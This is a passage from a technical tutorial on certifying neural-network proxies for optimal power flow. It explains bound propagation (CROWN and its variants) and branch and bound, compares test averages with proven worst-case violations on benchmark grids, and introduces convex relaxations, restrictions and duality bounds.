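For loads above 80 MW, the shortfall equals the overload, so its worst case is also 1 MW, at a load of 100 MW. But the formula now contains two ReLUs, so the solver needs two binary variables.

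The solver first relaxes the problem by letting each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1. Each ReLU's output can then lie anywhere between its true value and the straight line joining the endpoints of its graph. For the correct output, that line is $0.5d - 30$, which is zero at 60 MW and 20 at 100 MW. The relaxed problem is linear, so it is quick to solve. Its maximum is a shortfall of 9.4 MW at a load of 78.9 MW, where the relaxation allows a correct output of 9.4 MW even though the real one is zero. The true worst case can't exceed 9.4 MW, and it can't be below 1 MW because the actual shortfall at a load of 100 MW is 1 MW.

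To close this gap, the solver *branches*, splitting the problem into loads of at least 80 MW and loads below 80 MW. In the first case, both ReLUs are on and the shortfall is $0.1d - 9$, which never exceeds 1 MW. In the second, the correct output is zero and the network's output can't be negative, so there is no shortfall. The worst case is therefore exactly 1 MW, and one split was enough to settle both neurons.

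On a larger network, the solver keeps splitting cases. It discards a case once its relaxed bound is no higher than the worst violation already found, which can eliminate very many combinations at once. The highest bound among the remaining cases is always a valid upper limit on the worst case. As Venzke and colleagues explain, stopping the solver early still gives a certified bound, and any actual solution it has found gives a lower limit. The result is exact when the two limits are equal.

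The number of splits needed depends heavily on $l$ and $u$. If we knew only that the inputs to both ReLUs lie between −1,000 and 1,000, the first relaxation would allow a shortfall of 499 MW instead of 9.4 MW. One split would still be enough in this small example, but a network with hundreds of neurons could need vastly more. Nellikkath and colleagues saw this effect in a DC-OPF proxy for a 300-bus grid. With loose bounds on each neuron, the solver could prove only that the imbalance between production and demand stayed below 41.3% of maximum load. With tighter bounds and the same time limit, it found the exact worst case, 14.4%.

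### Interval bounds

*Bound propagation* computes limits on the output by passing limits on the input through the network, layer by layer, without a mixed-integer solver. The simplest version uses intervals:

- The load $d$ lies between 60 and 100.
- The neuron's input $0.9d - 71$ lies between −17 and 19.
- The local output $g$ lies between 0 and 19.
- The flow $d - g$ lies between $60 - 19 = 41$ and $100 - 0 = 100$.

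This proves that the flow never exceeds 100 MW, so the overload never exceeds 20 MW, but the real worst-case overload is only 1 MW. The bound is loose because it combines a load of 100 MW with a local output of zero, while the network's local output at that load is 19 MW. Intervals don't capture that $d$ and $g$ depend on the same load, and the bounds usually get looser with every layer.

Cutting the domain into smaller pieces tightens the interval bound, but slowly. For a piece of the range above 78.9 MW, the bound exceeds the piece's true maximum flow by 0.9 times the width of the piece. Getting within about 1 MW of the true maximum therefore requires pieces about 1 MW wide, or 40 pieces for the whole domain. Dividing the ranges of two loads that finely takes 1,600 pieces, and doing so for 99 loads takes more than $10^{158}$.

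### CROWN's linear bounds

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of linear functions instead of plain numbers. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

$$\alpha z \ \le\ \max(0, z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u - l}(z - l)$$

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU. The lower line passes through the origin and is valid for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

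CROWN then works backward from the output to the input. To find an upper bound on the flow in the example:

1. Write the flow in terms of the last layer's outputs: $f = d - g$.
2. Replace each ReLU output with one of its two lines. An output that increases the flow needs its upper line, and an output that reduces the flow needs its lower line. Here $g$ reduces the flow, so the lower line applies.
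3. Substitute the neuron's input, which gives $f \le d - \alpha(0.9d - 71)$. In a deeper network, repeat these steps until the formula contains only loads.
4. Find the maximum of the resulting linear function. This is easy because each load with a positive coefficient goes to its upper limit and each load with a negative coefficient goes to its lower limit.

With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is $f \le 0.1d + 71$, which is at most 81 MW. This matches the exact answer, without the need to consider the neuron's two states separately. The bound is much tighter than the one from intervals because $d$ stays in the formula, so most of the load cancels against the local output it causes.

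With $\alpha = 0$, the bound would be 100 MW, no better than the interval bound. To minimize the area between the ReLU and its lower line, CROWN sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. In the example, $u = 19$ and $l = -17$, so the rule narrowly gives $\alpha = 1$, the better slope.

The method also needs the bounds $l$ and $u$ on every neuron's input. It can find them by treating each neuron's input as the network's output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare the amount of computation in one backward pass to that of computing a gradient during training.

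### Adjustable slopes

CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can make the bound much looser when the domain shrinks. Suppose the load now varies only between 60 and 97 MW. The neuron's input then lies between −17 and 16.3, so the rule switches to $\alpha = 0$ and the bound on the flow rises from 81 to 97 MW, although the true maximum falls to 80.7 MW.

Xu and colleagues solve this problem by treating the slopes as adjustable parameters, a method now called α-CROWN. On the smaller domain, the bound is $97 - 16.3\alpha$. A gradient-based optimizer increases $\alpha$ to 1 and recovers the exact answer, 80.7 MW. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so if the optimizer chooses poorly, the bound is looser but still sound.

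In a deep network, the slopes also affect the bounds $l$ and $u$ on later neurons, and α-CROWN can optimize these bounds together with the final bound. This gives it an advantage over a linear program that treats each neuron's bounds as fixed. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN could produce tighter final bounds than such programs while running much faster.

However, no choice of slopes can remove all of the relaxation's error. For the shortfall with its two ReLUs, the best slope, $\tfrac{5}{9}$, gives a bound of 9.4 MW. The relaxed linear program gave the same bound, because optimizing the slopes is equivalent to solving that program when both use the same limits on each neuron. If an operator asked whether the shortfall always stays below 5 MW, α-CROWN would have to return "unknown", even though the true worst case is 1 MW.

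The overload and the shortfall have the same worst case, but one pass proves a bound of 1 MW for the overload and can't prove one below 9.4 MW for the shortfall. A loose bound may therefore come from how the specification is written and doesn't necessarily mean the network behaves badly.

### Splitting into cases

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It picks a neuron that can switch and considers the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z < 0$ separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation.

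The difficulty is that ordinary bound propagation can't make full use of the condition that defines a case. When $z < 0$ in the example, the local generator is off and the flow equals the load. Bound propagation over the original domain then gives a limit of 100 MW, even though this case contains only loads below 78.9 MW. β-CROWN brings the condition back with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Since $-z$ is positive in this case, adding $\beta$ times $-z$ can only raise the bound, so it remains valid:

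$$f \le d - \beta(0.9d - 71)$$

With $\beta = \tfrac{10}{9}$, the load cancels out and the bound of 78.9 MW is exact. The case $z \ge 0$ gives 81 MW as before, so the flow over the whole domain is at most 81 MW. As with the slopes, an optimizer searches for good multipliers, and any nonnegative multiplier gives a sound bound.

These multipliers also fix a problem with completeness. When a verifier splits several neurons, some combinations of cases contradict each other. In the shortfall example, the correct output can't be positive, which requires a load above 80 MW, while the network's neuron is off, which requires a load below 78.9 MW. Bound propagation without the conditions would report a possible shortfall of 20 MW for this combination, although no load belongs to it. There would be nothing left to split, so the verifier could never finish. Xu and colleagues identified this problem and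 called a linear-programming solver to detect such contradictions. In β-CROWN, the multipliers can often do the same job. Setting them to 8 for the condition $d - 80 \ge 0$ and 10 for the condition $71 - 0.9d > 0$ gives

$$s \le (d - 80) + 8(d - 80) + 10(71 - 0.9d) = -10$$

A bound of −10 MW is low enough to discard the case. Larger multipliers would lower the bound without limit, as expected for a case that contains no loads.

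*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) attributes much of the method's speed to not having to solve a linear program for each case. Instead, a graphics processor can compute bounds for thousands of cases at once.

A verifier can also split the range of a load instead of splitting a neuron. Li and colleagues describe a rule that picks the load with the largest product of range width and coefficient in the linear bound. This works well for systems with few inputs but becomes much less effective with many.

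AC-OPF adds a further difficulty because its equations contain squares and products, which don't become linear when split at zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method that allows splits at other points. Before verification, GenBaB calculates which split leaves the least space between the upper and lower lines for each of many possible ranges, and stores the results in a table.

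For example, when a voltage $v$ ranges from 0.90 to 1.10 pu, the straight line joining the endpoints of $v^2$ rises up to 0.01 above the curve. Splitting the range at 1.00 pu reduces the largest gap to 0.0025. Each further halving divides the gap by four but never eliminates it, whereas one split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side. A verifier may therefore never prove a property that holds with no margin. In most applications, the number of splits needed to prove properties that hold by a small margin matters more.

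The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, usually runs the methods that need the least computation first. Li and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which the tool searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds without splitting, and starts splitting only if neither step gives an answer.

### Turning yes or no into a number

α,β-CROWN can check whether the overload stays below a chosen threshold, but an operator wants to know how large the overload can get. Giraud and colleagues find out with a binary search. They keep a lower value $L$ and an upper value $U$, test the threshold halfway between them, and move one of the two depending on the answer. If the verifier proves the threshold, it becomes the new $U$. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the violation at that load becomes the new $L$.

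In the example, interval bounds provide a starting value of 20 MW for $U$, and $L$ starts at zero. With a tolerance of 0.5 MW, the search could go as follows:

| Threshold tested (MW) | Answer | $L$ (MW) | $U$ (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Verified | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | Verified | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5 | Verified | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | Verified | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.625 | Falsified: a load of 98 MW causes an overload of 0.8 MW | 0.8 | 1.25 |

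The search stops here because $L$ and $U$ are less than 0.5 MW apart. It returns 1.25 MW, a certified bound above the true worst case of 1 MW.

If the verifier times out, $L$ and $U$ can end up close together even when the bound is loose. When the verifier times out on a threshold, Giraud and colleagues raise $L$ to that threshold and test higher ones, which are easier to prove. If this happened at 2.5 MW in the example, the search would continue between 2.5 and 5 MW and might return about 2.8 MW. That is still a valid certified bound, because the verifier proved every value assigned to $U$. But $L$ would be 2.5 MW even though no load causes an overload that large, and the true worst case would be well below it.

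The starting value of $U$ also needs a proof. If every query times out, the search returns that value unchanged, so without a proof it would report a guess as a guarantee.

A large certified bound can therefore mean that the network performs badly on some input, that the relaxation is too loose, or that the verifier ran out of time. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large generator-power bounds on their bigger grids mainly to loose relaxations and time limits that cut the search short. How much each cause contributed can't be determined from the bound alone.

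### Searching for bad inputs

Searching for load patterns that cause violations can help tell these explanations apart. The worst case is at least as bad as any violation found, so the largest one found is a lower bound.

Nellikkath and colleagues begin with the fifty load patterns in their data that cause the largest violations. For each pattern, they calculate how the violation would change if each load rose slightly, then move all the loads a small step in the direction that makes the violation worse. If a step takes a load outside the operating domain, they reset that load to the nearest limit. They repeat this many times. The procedure is called *projected gradient ascent* and uses the same software that trains the network.

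In the example, a search that starts from a load of 93 MW moves up to 100 MW, the true worst case, because the overload grows with the load. A search that starts from 85 MW would stay there, because the overload is zero at every load below 90 MW and the gradient gives no direction to follow. This is one reason to start from cases that already violate a limit.

The search can also stop at the wrong place. Suppose it starts at a load of 79.5 MW, where the network's local output is 0.55 MW too high, so the shortfall is −0.55 MW. Reducing the load raises the shortfall until it reaches zero at 78.9 MW, where the search gets stuck. To find the shortfall of 1 MW, it would have had to increase the load instead, past the low point at 80 MW. Starting from many different loads makes this less likely but can't rule it out, so a search that finds no shortfall never proves that a network is safe.

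Gradient search also speeds up exact verification. Branch and bound can discard a case once its upper bound is no higher than the worst violation found so far, so finding a severe violation early lets the solver discard more cases. Nellikkath and colleagues start the solver from the results of their gradient search.

For a proxy of a 793-bus grid, gradient search found a load pattern that caused a power imbalance of 28.9% of maximum load. The solver found a slightly worse pattern, at 29.7%, and proved that no pattern could cause an imbalance above 61.8%. The true worst case therefore lies between 29.7% and 61.8%. With more computing time, the solver could narrow this range by finding a worse pattern or proving a tighter bound.

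## How far apart are average and worst-case compliance?

A network can respect its limits at most loads and still break one badly at a few. The one-neuron network from the previous section does this on a small scale. If its load is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100 MW, three quarters of the possible loads cause no overload. Above 90 MW, the overload climbs steadily from zero to 1 MW. Averaged over the whole range, it is

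$$\frac{1}{40}\int_{90}^{100} (0.1x - 9)\,dx = 0.125 \text{ MW}$$

which is an eighth of the worst case. Testing would find the worst case easily here, because the highest of 100 random loads would usually exceed 99 MW, where the overload is at least 0.9 MW. On grids with dozens or hundreds of separate loads, testing does much worse.

### The first measurements

Venzke and colleagues were the first to measure this gap for OPF, in 2020. They trained five networks for each of seven DC-OPF test grids with 9 to 300 buses, using the 150 neurons and 100,000 sampled load patterns described earlier. For every sampled pattern, they recorded the largest violation at any generator and on any line. They then used the mixed-integer encoding to compute the worst case over the whole operating domain, which took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

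The table gives their results in megawatts, averaged over the five networks for each grid. Each group of numbers lists, in order, the average over test loads, the empirical maximum over all 100,000 samples, and the proven worst case.

| Buses | Loads | Generators: average | Sampled maximum | Worst case | Lines: average | Sampled maximum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
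| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The worst-case violation was on average 6.7 times the largest violation in the samples. The median ratio was lower, about 5, because one result raises the average: the worst line overload on the 118-bus grid was 32.7 times the largest one in the samples. The worst case was 255 times the average violation on test data, which is the measure many papers report.

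For generators, the ratio rises with every increase in grid size, from 1.1 on the 9-bus grid to 7.7 on the 300-bus grid. When there are only three loads, 100,000 samples cover the domain densely and come close to the true maximum, but when there are 199, the same number of samples leaves almost all of the domain untested.

A clean test record is sometimes accurate. On the 57-bus grid, none of the samples overloaded a line, and the proof mentioned earlier establishes that no load pattern in the domain could. But the largest violation of generator limits in the samples was 4.2 MW, while the largest possible was 23.7 MW.

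Loose bounds can't explain these gaps, because the solver ran to completion on every one of these problems. The figures are therefore exact, except that a shortcut with fixed neurons could make them too low. In later work, Giraud and colleagues report a largest test violation of 0.75 pu and a certified bound of 3,820 pu for generator power in one AC-OPF network, but that bound is loose, which greatly inflates the gap.

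### Distance from the best dispatch, and cost

Venzke and colleagues also asked how far the predicted dispatch can be from the optimal one. This is harder to compute, because the calculation needs the optimal dispatch at every load the solver considers. DC-OPF is linear, so a dispatch is optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The researchers added these conditions to the encoding, along with more binary variables. The 118-bus problems then took 25.6 minutes on average, and the solver could not finish the 162-bus and 300-bus problems within three hours.

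The neural network's error for each generator is measured as a percentage of that generator's operating range. On the 118-bus grid, the largest error in the samples was 35.0%, but the worst case was 265.7%. On the 57-bus grid, the largest error in the samples was 0.5% and the worst case was 18.6%, which is 37.9 times as much.

Costs were much less alarming. On the five grids where the solver finished, the dispatch's excess cost was never more than 3.8% of the cost of the fully loaded system. The samples still understated the worst case on most of these grids. On the 118-bus grid, for example, the largest excess in the samples was 0.2%, while the proven worst case was 1.6%.

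Those percentages are low partly because the calculation adds no penalty for overloaded lines. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies a proxy with a balance repair like the one described earlier, and in that study each overload adds a penalty to the cost. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) cites this work as evidence that a proxy can have an average cost gap below 1% and a worst-case gap above 100%. A bound on cost therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it includes penalties for violations.

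### Why the worst cases are so bad

One cause is that a single generator, the *slack generator*, makes up the difference between production and demand, so the errors from all the other generators add up there. Its bus is called the *slack bus*. On the 118-bus grid, the network predicts 18 outputs. If each prediction is off by 10 MW and the signs are random, the total error is typically about 42 MW. If all 18 predictions are 10 MW too low, the slack generator has to produce an extra 180 MW.

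Random test loads mostly produce errors that partly cancel, while a worst-case search looks for the load at which they add up. The worst generator violation was at the slack generator in 18 of the 35 networks, compared with about 7 expected if every generator on a grid were equally likely to have it. In 24 of the 35, the worst overload was on a line connected directly to the slack bus, where the accumulated error enters the grid.

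The other cause is the edge of the training domain, where Venzke and colleagues found the loads that caused the worst violations. In the one-neuron example, the overload grows by 0.1 MW for each extra megawatt of load until the domain ends at 100 MW. A larger ReLU network is also linear over small regions, so a violation keeps growing in some direction until the network's slope changes or the domain ends.

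Random samples rarely reach the parts of the boundary where many loads are extreme together. Suppose the 100 MW load in the example consists of 99 equal customers, each varying independently between 60% and 100% of its own maximum. The network still receives only the total as input. The worst case is still a 1 MW overload, which occurs when every customer is at maximum. But the total now averages 80 MW with a standard deviation of only 1.2 MW, because high and low customers offset each other. An overload requires a total above 90 MW, which has a probability below one in $10^{17}$. The highest total in 100,000 samples would be around 85 MW, so the average and maximum violations measured in the test would both be zero.

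The same thing happens on realistic grids. In *PGLearn*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) varied each load independently on a 1,354-bus grid and found that total demand covered only a very narrow range. They note that most earlier studies generated their data this way, and that a model trained on such data can't be expected to work outside that range. Their method first multiplies all loads by a common factor, drawn from a range 40 percentage points wide, and then varies each load individually by up to 20%.

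Venzke and colleagues sampled each load independently across its full range, so their data included very few cases where the whole grid was heavily or lightly loaded. Part of the gap they measured may come from this sampling. Testing on correlated samples would probably have revealed larger violations, and training on them might also have made the worst cases milder.

### Narrowing the domain after training

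If the worst cases are at the edge, one remedy is to train on a wide range of loads and then use the network only on a narrower one. Venzke and colleagues tested this by cutting the same amount, $\delta$, from both ends of every load's range:

$$(0.6 + \delta)\,d^{\max} \le d \le (1.0 - \delta)\,d^{\max}$$

They recomputed the worst cases for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids without changing the neural networks. With $\delta = 0.08$, which keeps each load between 68% and 92% of its maximum, every worst case fell below 20% of its original value. On the 118-bus grid, the worst case at the generators fell from 997.8 MW to less than 200 MW. The one-neuron example behaves similarly. Its load stops at 92 MW, so the worst overload is 0.2 MW, and narrowing the range to between 70 and 90 MW removes the overload.

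Shrinking the domain this way improves the guarantee without new training, but it excludes far more than it seems to. Each load keeps 60% of its range, so with 99 loads the remaining domain has $0.6^{99}$, or about $10^{-22}$, of the original volume. Most of the excluded combinations will never occur, but the smaller domain also leaves out the heaviest loads.

An operator who wants a guarantee up to 100% would therefore have to train beyond 100%. That is difficult on these grids because DC-OPF often has no solution above 100%, so the neural network has no correct dispatch to learn from. The operator could keep only the heavier cases that have a solution, but the training data would then be sparse near the edge again. Training beyond the range is easier at the light end, where there is plenty of spare capacity.

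### A better average doesn't mean a better worst case

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis found in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) that average and worst-case compliance don't necessarily improve together, so developers can't assume that improving the average will improve the worst case. They compared a standard network with four versions that were also penalized during training for violating the problem's equations. Three penalized only violations of generator limits, using the size of the violation, its square or an exponential function of it. The fourth penalized departures from the full set of KKT conditions. The penalties don't require a known correct answer, so the researchers could also apply them at 50,000 load patterns that no solver had solved.

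On the 118-bus grid, these were the violations in megawatts:

| Training objective | Generators: average | Generators: worst case | Lines: average | Lines: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.66 | 572 | 2.75 | 252 |
| Penalty on size | 1.57 | 246 | 5.87 | 131 |
| Penalty on square | 0.58 | 209 | 2.54 | 94 |
| Exponential penalty | 3.23 | 177 | 5.92 | 114 |
| KKT conditions | 3.01 | 209 | 4.60 | 95 |

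The exponential penalty gave the highest average generator violation of the five but the lowest worst-case violation. A developer choosing between that network and the standard one by test average would pick the standard one, whose worst violation is more than three times as large. Reducing the average and reducing the worst case don't always conflict. The squared penalty improved on the standard network in all four columns, and on a 162-bus grid the exponential penalty cut the average generator violation from 8.65 to 1.12 MW and the worst case from 1,725 to 672 MW.

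These comparisons somewhat favor worst-case results, because the researchers tuned each penalty's weight to minimize the worst generator violation. With different weights, some of the averages might have been better. Still, the test averages alone would not have shown which of these networks was safest.

### What testing can establish

Testing can still bound the probability $p$ that a network breaks a limit on a random load. The probability that $n$ independent loads all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is $3/n$, this is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%. So if all $n$ tests are clean, we can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works for any $n$ above about 30.

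With 20,000 clean tests, the bound on $p$ is 0.015%. A grid that dispatches every five minutes does so about 105,000 times a year, so a violation rate just under the bound would mean about 16 bad dispatches annually. The bound also holds with only 95% confidence, and even when it holds, it still allows some violations. On this second limitation, the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that guarantees of this kind ensure the constraint holds for most cases, not over the entire space, which may not be good enough for a safety-critical system.

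The rule also doesn't limit how large a violation can be. A version of it applies to the empirical maximum. After $n$ independent tests, the probability that a new load causes a violation above that maximum is below about $3/n$, again with 95% confidence. If the 100,000 samples for the 118-bus grid had been independent tests, they would have shown that fewer than about 3 loads in 100,000 cause a generator violation above 149.4 MW, but not whether those violations are 150 MW or 997.8 MW.

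The samples don't strictly qualify even for this, because the networks trained on 80% of them and the researchers used the other 20% to decide which version of each network to keep. The samples also aren't independent, because they came from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them more evenly by dividing each load's range into equal slices and using every slice once.

More basically, the bound holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. In the example with 99 customers, 100,000 tests without a violation give a bound of 0.003%, and the true probability is far lower if the customers' demands vary independently. But if cold weather makes their demands rise and fall together, so that the total is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100 MW, the line overloads a quarter of the time. The average violation rises from practically zero to 0.125 MW, even though the network and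 its worst case are the same.

### Do the worst cases ever happen?

The obvious objection is that an operator may never meet the worst-case load. Klamkin and colleagues argue in their paper on self-certifying proxies that using verification to screen proxies leads to "overly pessimistic conclusions". They prefer to check each prediction and call a solver when the check fails. They have a point about domains in which every load varies freely, because these include the implausible patterns mentioned earlier, such as one neighborhood at its peak while the next is at its minimum. It would be a mistake to reject a proxy because of such a pattern.

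However, real demand is not a set of independent draws either. A cold front raises heating demand across a whole region at once, a pattern that independent samples almost never contain. Even historical data may contain few similar cases to the coming winter, for which PJM (2026) forecasts a peak of about 147,500 MW, which would be a winter record. The grid also has less room for error in such weather. *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026) reports that the US power system ran "very close to the edge" during Winter Storm Fern.

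Transmission lines also matter more at these times, because regions rely on power from their neighbors. Federal regulators and the reliability watchdog NERC found that transfers between regions played a key role in avoiding planned blackouts in early 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*). For the following winter, NERC warned parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England about transmission constraints in extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). A proxy whose overloads occur mostly on the coldest days would therefore fail when operators most need it.

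This answers only part of the objection, because a heavily loaded grid isn't necessarily the worst case for a network. A load pattern can be on the boundary of the domain without every load being at its maximum. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence, because their domain separates system-wide changes in demand from local variation. On a 300-bus grid, they first kept every load within 5% of its reference value. Some pattern in this domain made the proxy's dispatch cost $546,038 more than the best one, including any penalties for overloaded lines. When they also let system-wide demand rise or fall by 5%, the worst gap increased only to $651,164.

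So about 84% of the worst gap was possible on a day that would look fairly ordinary to an operator. The exact combination of small local deviations might still be very unlikely. But no single load in it is unusual, so an operator could not easily recognize the danger from total demand.

The best response to the objection is probably to keep the worst-case analysis but make the domain more realistic. Venzke and colleagues' method accepts any domain that linear inequalities can describe. Engineers could limit how much neighboring loads differ from each other, or how far each load departs from a system-wide level, as Chen and colleagues do. This would exclude many of the absurd patterns and keep the cold snaps. Someone would still have to decide which patterns are plausible, and the loads during a storm unlike any on record could fall outside the chosen domain.

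## What do convex approximations make provable?

Venzke and colleagues could compute exact worst cases because DC-OPF's equations are linear, so the solver only had to split the network's ReLUs into linear pieces. The AC equations multiply voltages together, and no finite number of splits makes a product linear. To prove anything about AC-OPF, researchers usually replace its equations with an approximation that solvers handle better. The direction of the approximation's error determines what they can prove.

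### Relaxations, restrictions and linearizations

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A disk is convex and a ring is not. When both the cost and the set of allowed solutions are convex, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a solver can't get stuck at a merely local optimum.

The physics of even a single line is nonconvex. Suppose a plant sends $p$ MW along a line to a load, and the line loses $\ell = 0.0002p^2$ MW as heat. The line loses 2 MW at an output of 100 MW and nothing at zero output. The midpoint between these two states is an output of 50 MW with a loss of 1 MW. That state is physically impossible, because the real loss at 50 MW is 0.5 MW.

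A *relaxation* fixes this by allowing more points. If we replace the equation with $\ell \ge 0.0002p^2$, the allowed points are all those on or above the curve. They form a convex region that still contains every real state. For a load of 98 MW, the cheapest relaxed solution is an output of 100 MW, which is also the real answer because extra losses only add cost. Now suppose the plant cannot run below 110 MW. In reality, at least 107.6 MW would reach the load, so production and demand can't balance. The relaxed problem still has a solution, in which the plant produces 110 MW and the line loses 12 MW, about five times the real loss.

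A relaxation contains every feasible point of the original problem, but it may also contain infeasible ones. Its lowest cost is therefore never above the true lowest cost, and if the relaxation is empty, the original problem has no feasible point either. For example, when a plant has a capacity of 120 MW, the relaxed problem has no solution for a load of 118 MW, which proves that the plant can't serve that load. CROWN's certified bounds on violations rest on the same reasoning, since its lines around each ReLU are a relaxation.

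A *restriction* is a smaller set that contains only real solutions. *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets* (2018) constructs one for the AC equations, a convex set of power injections for each of which a solution within the operating limits must exist. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and the single line shows how. The plant's output has to satisfy

$$p = d + 0.0002p^2$$

where $d$ is the load. Take any load from 90 to 110 MW and any output from 90 to 115 MW. The right-hand side then lies between 91.6 and 112.6 MW, which is inside the range we assumed for $p$. A continuous function that maps an interval into itself must leave at least one point where it is, and that point solves the equation. So every load from 90 to 110 MW has a solution that keeps the plant below 115 MW, and we never had to find it. Brouwer's theorem extends this argument to any number of variables.

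But a restriction can exclude good solutions. For a load of 113 MW, the right-hand side can reach 115.6 MW and the proof fails, even though the plant can serve up to 117.1 MW. An operator who accepted only dispatches inside the restriction might have to use a more expensive plant unnecessarily.

*Feasible Path Identification in Optimal Power Flow with Sequential Convex Restriction* (2019) adds line limits to the theorem. The only heavy computation is inverting one matrix at a known operating point. In *Constructing Convex Inner Approximations of Steady-State Security Regions* (2017), finding the region is a nonconvex problem, but any feasible solution gives a valid region, so a poor search only makes the region smaller.

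Restrictions might supply a certificate that some learned proxies lack. Some of Giraud and colleagues' networks predict only generator settings, and a power-flow solver then computes the remaining voltages and flows. Bound propagation can't pass through that solver because it is iterative, so the line flows for these networks have no certificate. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for certified enclosures of the solver's answer. With a restriction, a verifier would only need to prove that the predicted settings always fall inside it.

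DC-OPF is an approximation of AC-OPF, but neither a relaxation nor a restriction of it. For the single line, it sets $\ell = 0$, which is correct only when the plant produces nothing. Baker showed that, under certain assumptions, no dispatch satisfies both DC-OPF and AC-OPF. The cost of a DC-OPF solution is usually too low because it leaves out losses. It can also be too high if the linear model overestimates the flow on a congested line and an expensive plant is dispatched to relieve it. Without a separate bound on the approximation error, we can't use a DC-OPF result to prove anything about AC-OPF.

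| Approximation | Its lowest cost, compared with AC-OPF's | A solution inside it | If it has no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | Never higher | May be infeasible | AC-OPF has none either |
| Restriction | Never lower | Is feasible | Proves nothing |
| DC-OPF | Higher or lower | Is not AC-feasible | Proves nothing |

### Lower bounds from duality

Even a relaxed problem takes time to solve, but a valid lower bound on its cost doesn't require solving it. Suppose the problem is to minimize $f(y)$ subject to $h(y) = 0$ and $g(y) \le 0$. Choose any multipliers $\lambda$ and any $\mu \ge 0$, and compute

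$$D(\lambda, \mu) = \min_y \left[ f(y) + \lambda^{\top} h(y) + \mu^{\top} g(y) \right]$$

At any feasible $y$, the second term is zero and the third is zero or negative, so the expression in brackets is at most $f(y)$. The minimum over all $y$ can't be higher than that, so $D(\lambda, \mu)$ never exceeds the cost of any feasible solution. This property, called *weak duality*, also holds for nonconvex problems. Convexity makes the minimum easy to compute and, under mild conditions, ensures that the best choice of multipliers gives a bound equal to the optimal cost.

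On the toy grid with three buses, plants at A and B charge 20 and 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, the load is 90 MW, and the line from A to C can carry 50 MW. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the power balance and $\mu$ the one for the line. The bracket becomes

$$90\lambda - 50\mu + p_A\left(20 - \lambda + \tfrac{2}{3}\mu\right) + p_B\left(40 - \lambda + \tfrac{1}{3}\mu\right)$$

The outputs can't be negative, so the minimum is $90\lambda - 50\mu$ if neither factor in parentheses is negative. Multipliers that meet this condition are *dual feasible*. With $\lambda = \mu = 60$, both factors are zero and the bound is 2,400 dollars, which is the cost of the best dispatch.

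A worse guess still gives a valid lower bound, provided it is dual feasible. If we guess $\mu = 50$, the largest dual feasible $\lambda$ is 53.3, and the bound is 2,300 dollars. Keeping $\lambda = 60$ would violate dual feasibility, and the formula would return 2,900 dollars, which is more than the true optimum and therefore not a lower bound.

These bounds can also show that a prediction is infeasible. The toy proxy's dispatch cost 2,340 dollars, which is below the best lower bound on the cost of any feasible dispatch, so it must violate at least one constraint. The weaker bound of 2,300 dollars would not have shown this. A cost above the bound never proves that a dispatch is feasible.

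### The second-order cone relaxation

For AC-OPF, a widely used convex relaxation goes back to Jabr, who developed it for tree-shaped distribution networks. It gives new names to the nonlinear terms. For a line between buses $i$ and $j$ with voltage magnitudes $v$ and angles $\theta$, let

$$w_i = v_i^2, \quad c_{ij} = v_i v_j \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j), \quad s_{ij} = v_i v_j \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

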